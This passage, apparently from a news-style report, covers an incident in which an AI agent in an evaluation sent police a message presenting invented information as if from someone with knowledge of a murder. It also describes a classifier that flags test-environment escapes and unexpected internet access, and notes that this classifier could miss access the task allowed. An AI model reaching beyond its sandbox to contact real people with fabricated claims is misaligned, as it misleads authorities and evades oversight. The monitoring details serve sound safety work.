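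Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content for its task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but says its view may change with further analysis. This explanation is reasonable given the assigned task. The police objected that an AI had presented invented information as if it came from someone with knowledge of a murder, and the message did do that, whatever led Claude to write it.

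Earlier detection requires checks that run while the agent works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The agent that sent the tip had been assigned to work on web pages, so a check for unexpected access might not have stopped it.

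Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built tools that, in tests, blocked all the cases in the October report. Those tests used behaviour the company already knew about. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions.
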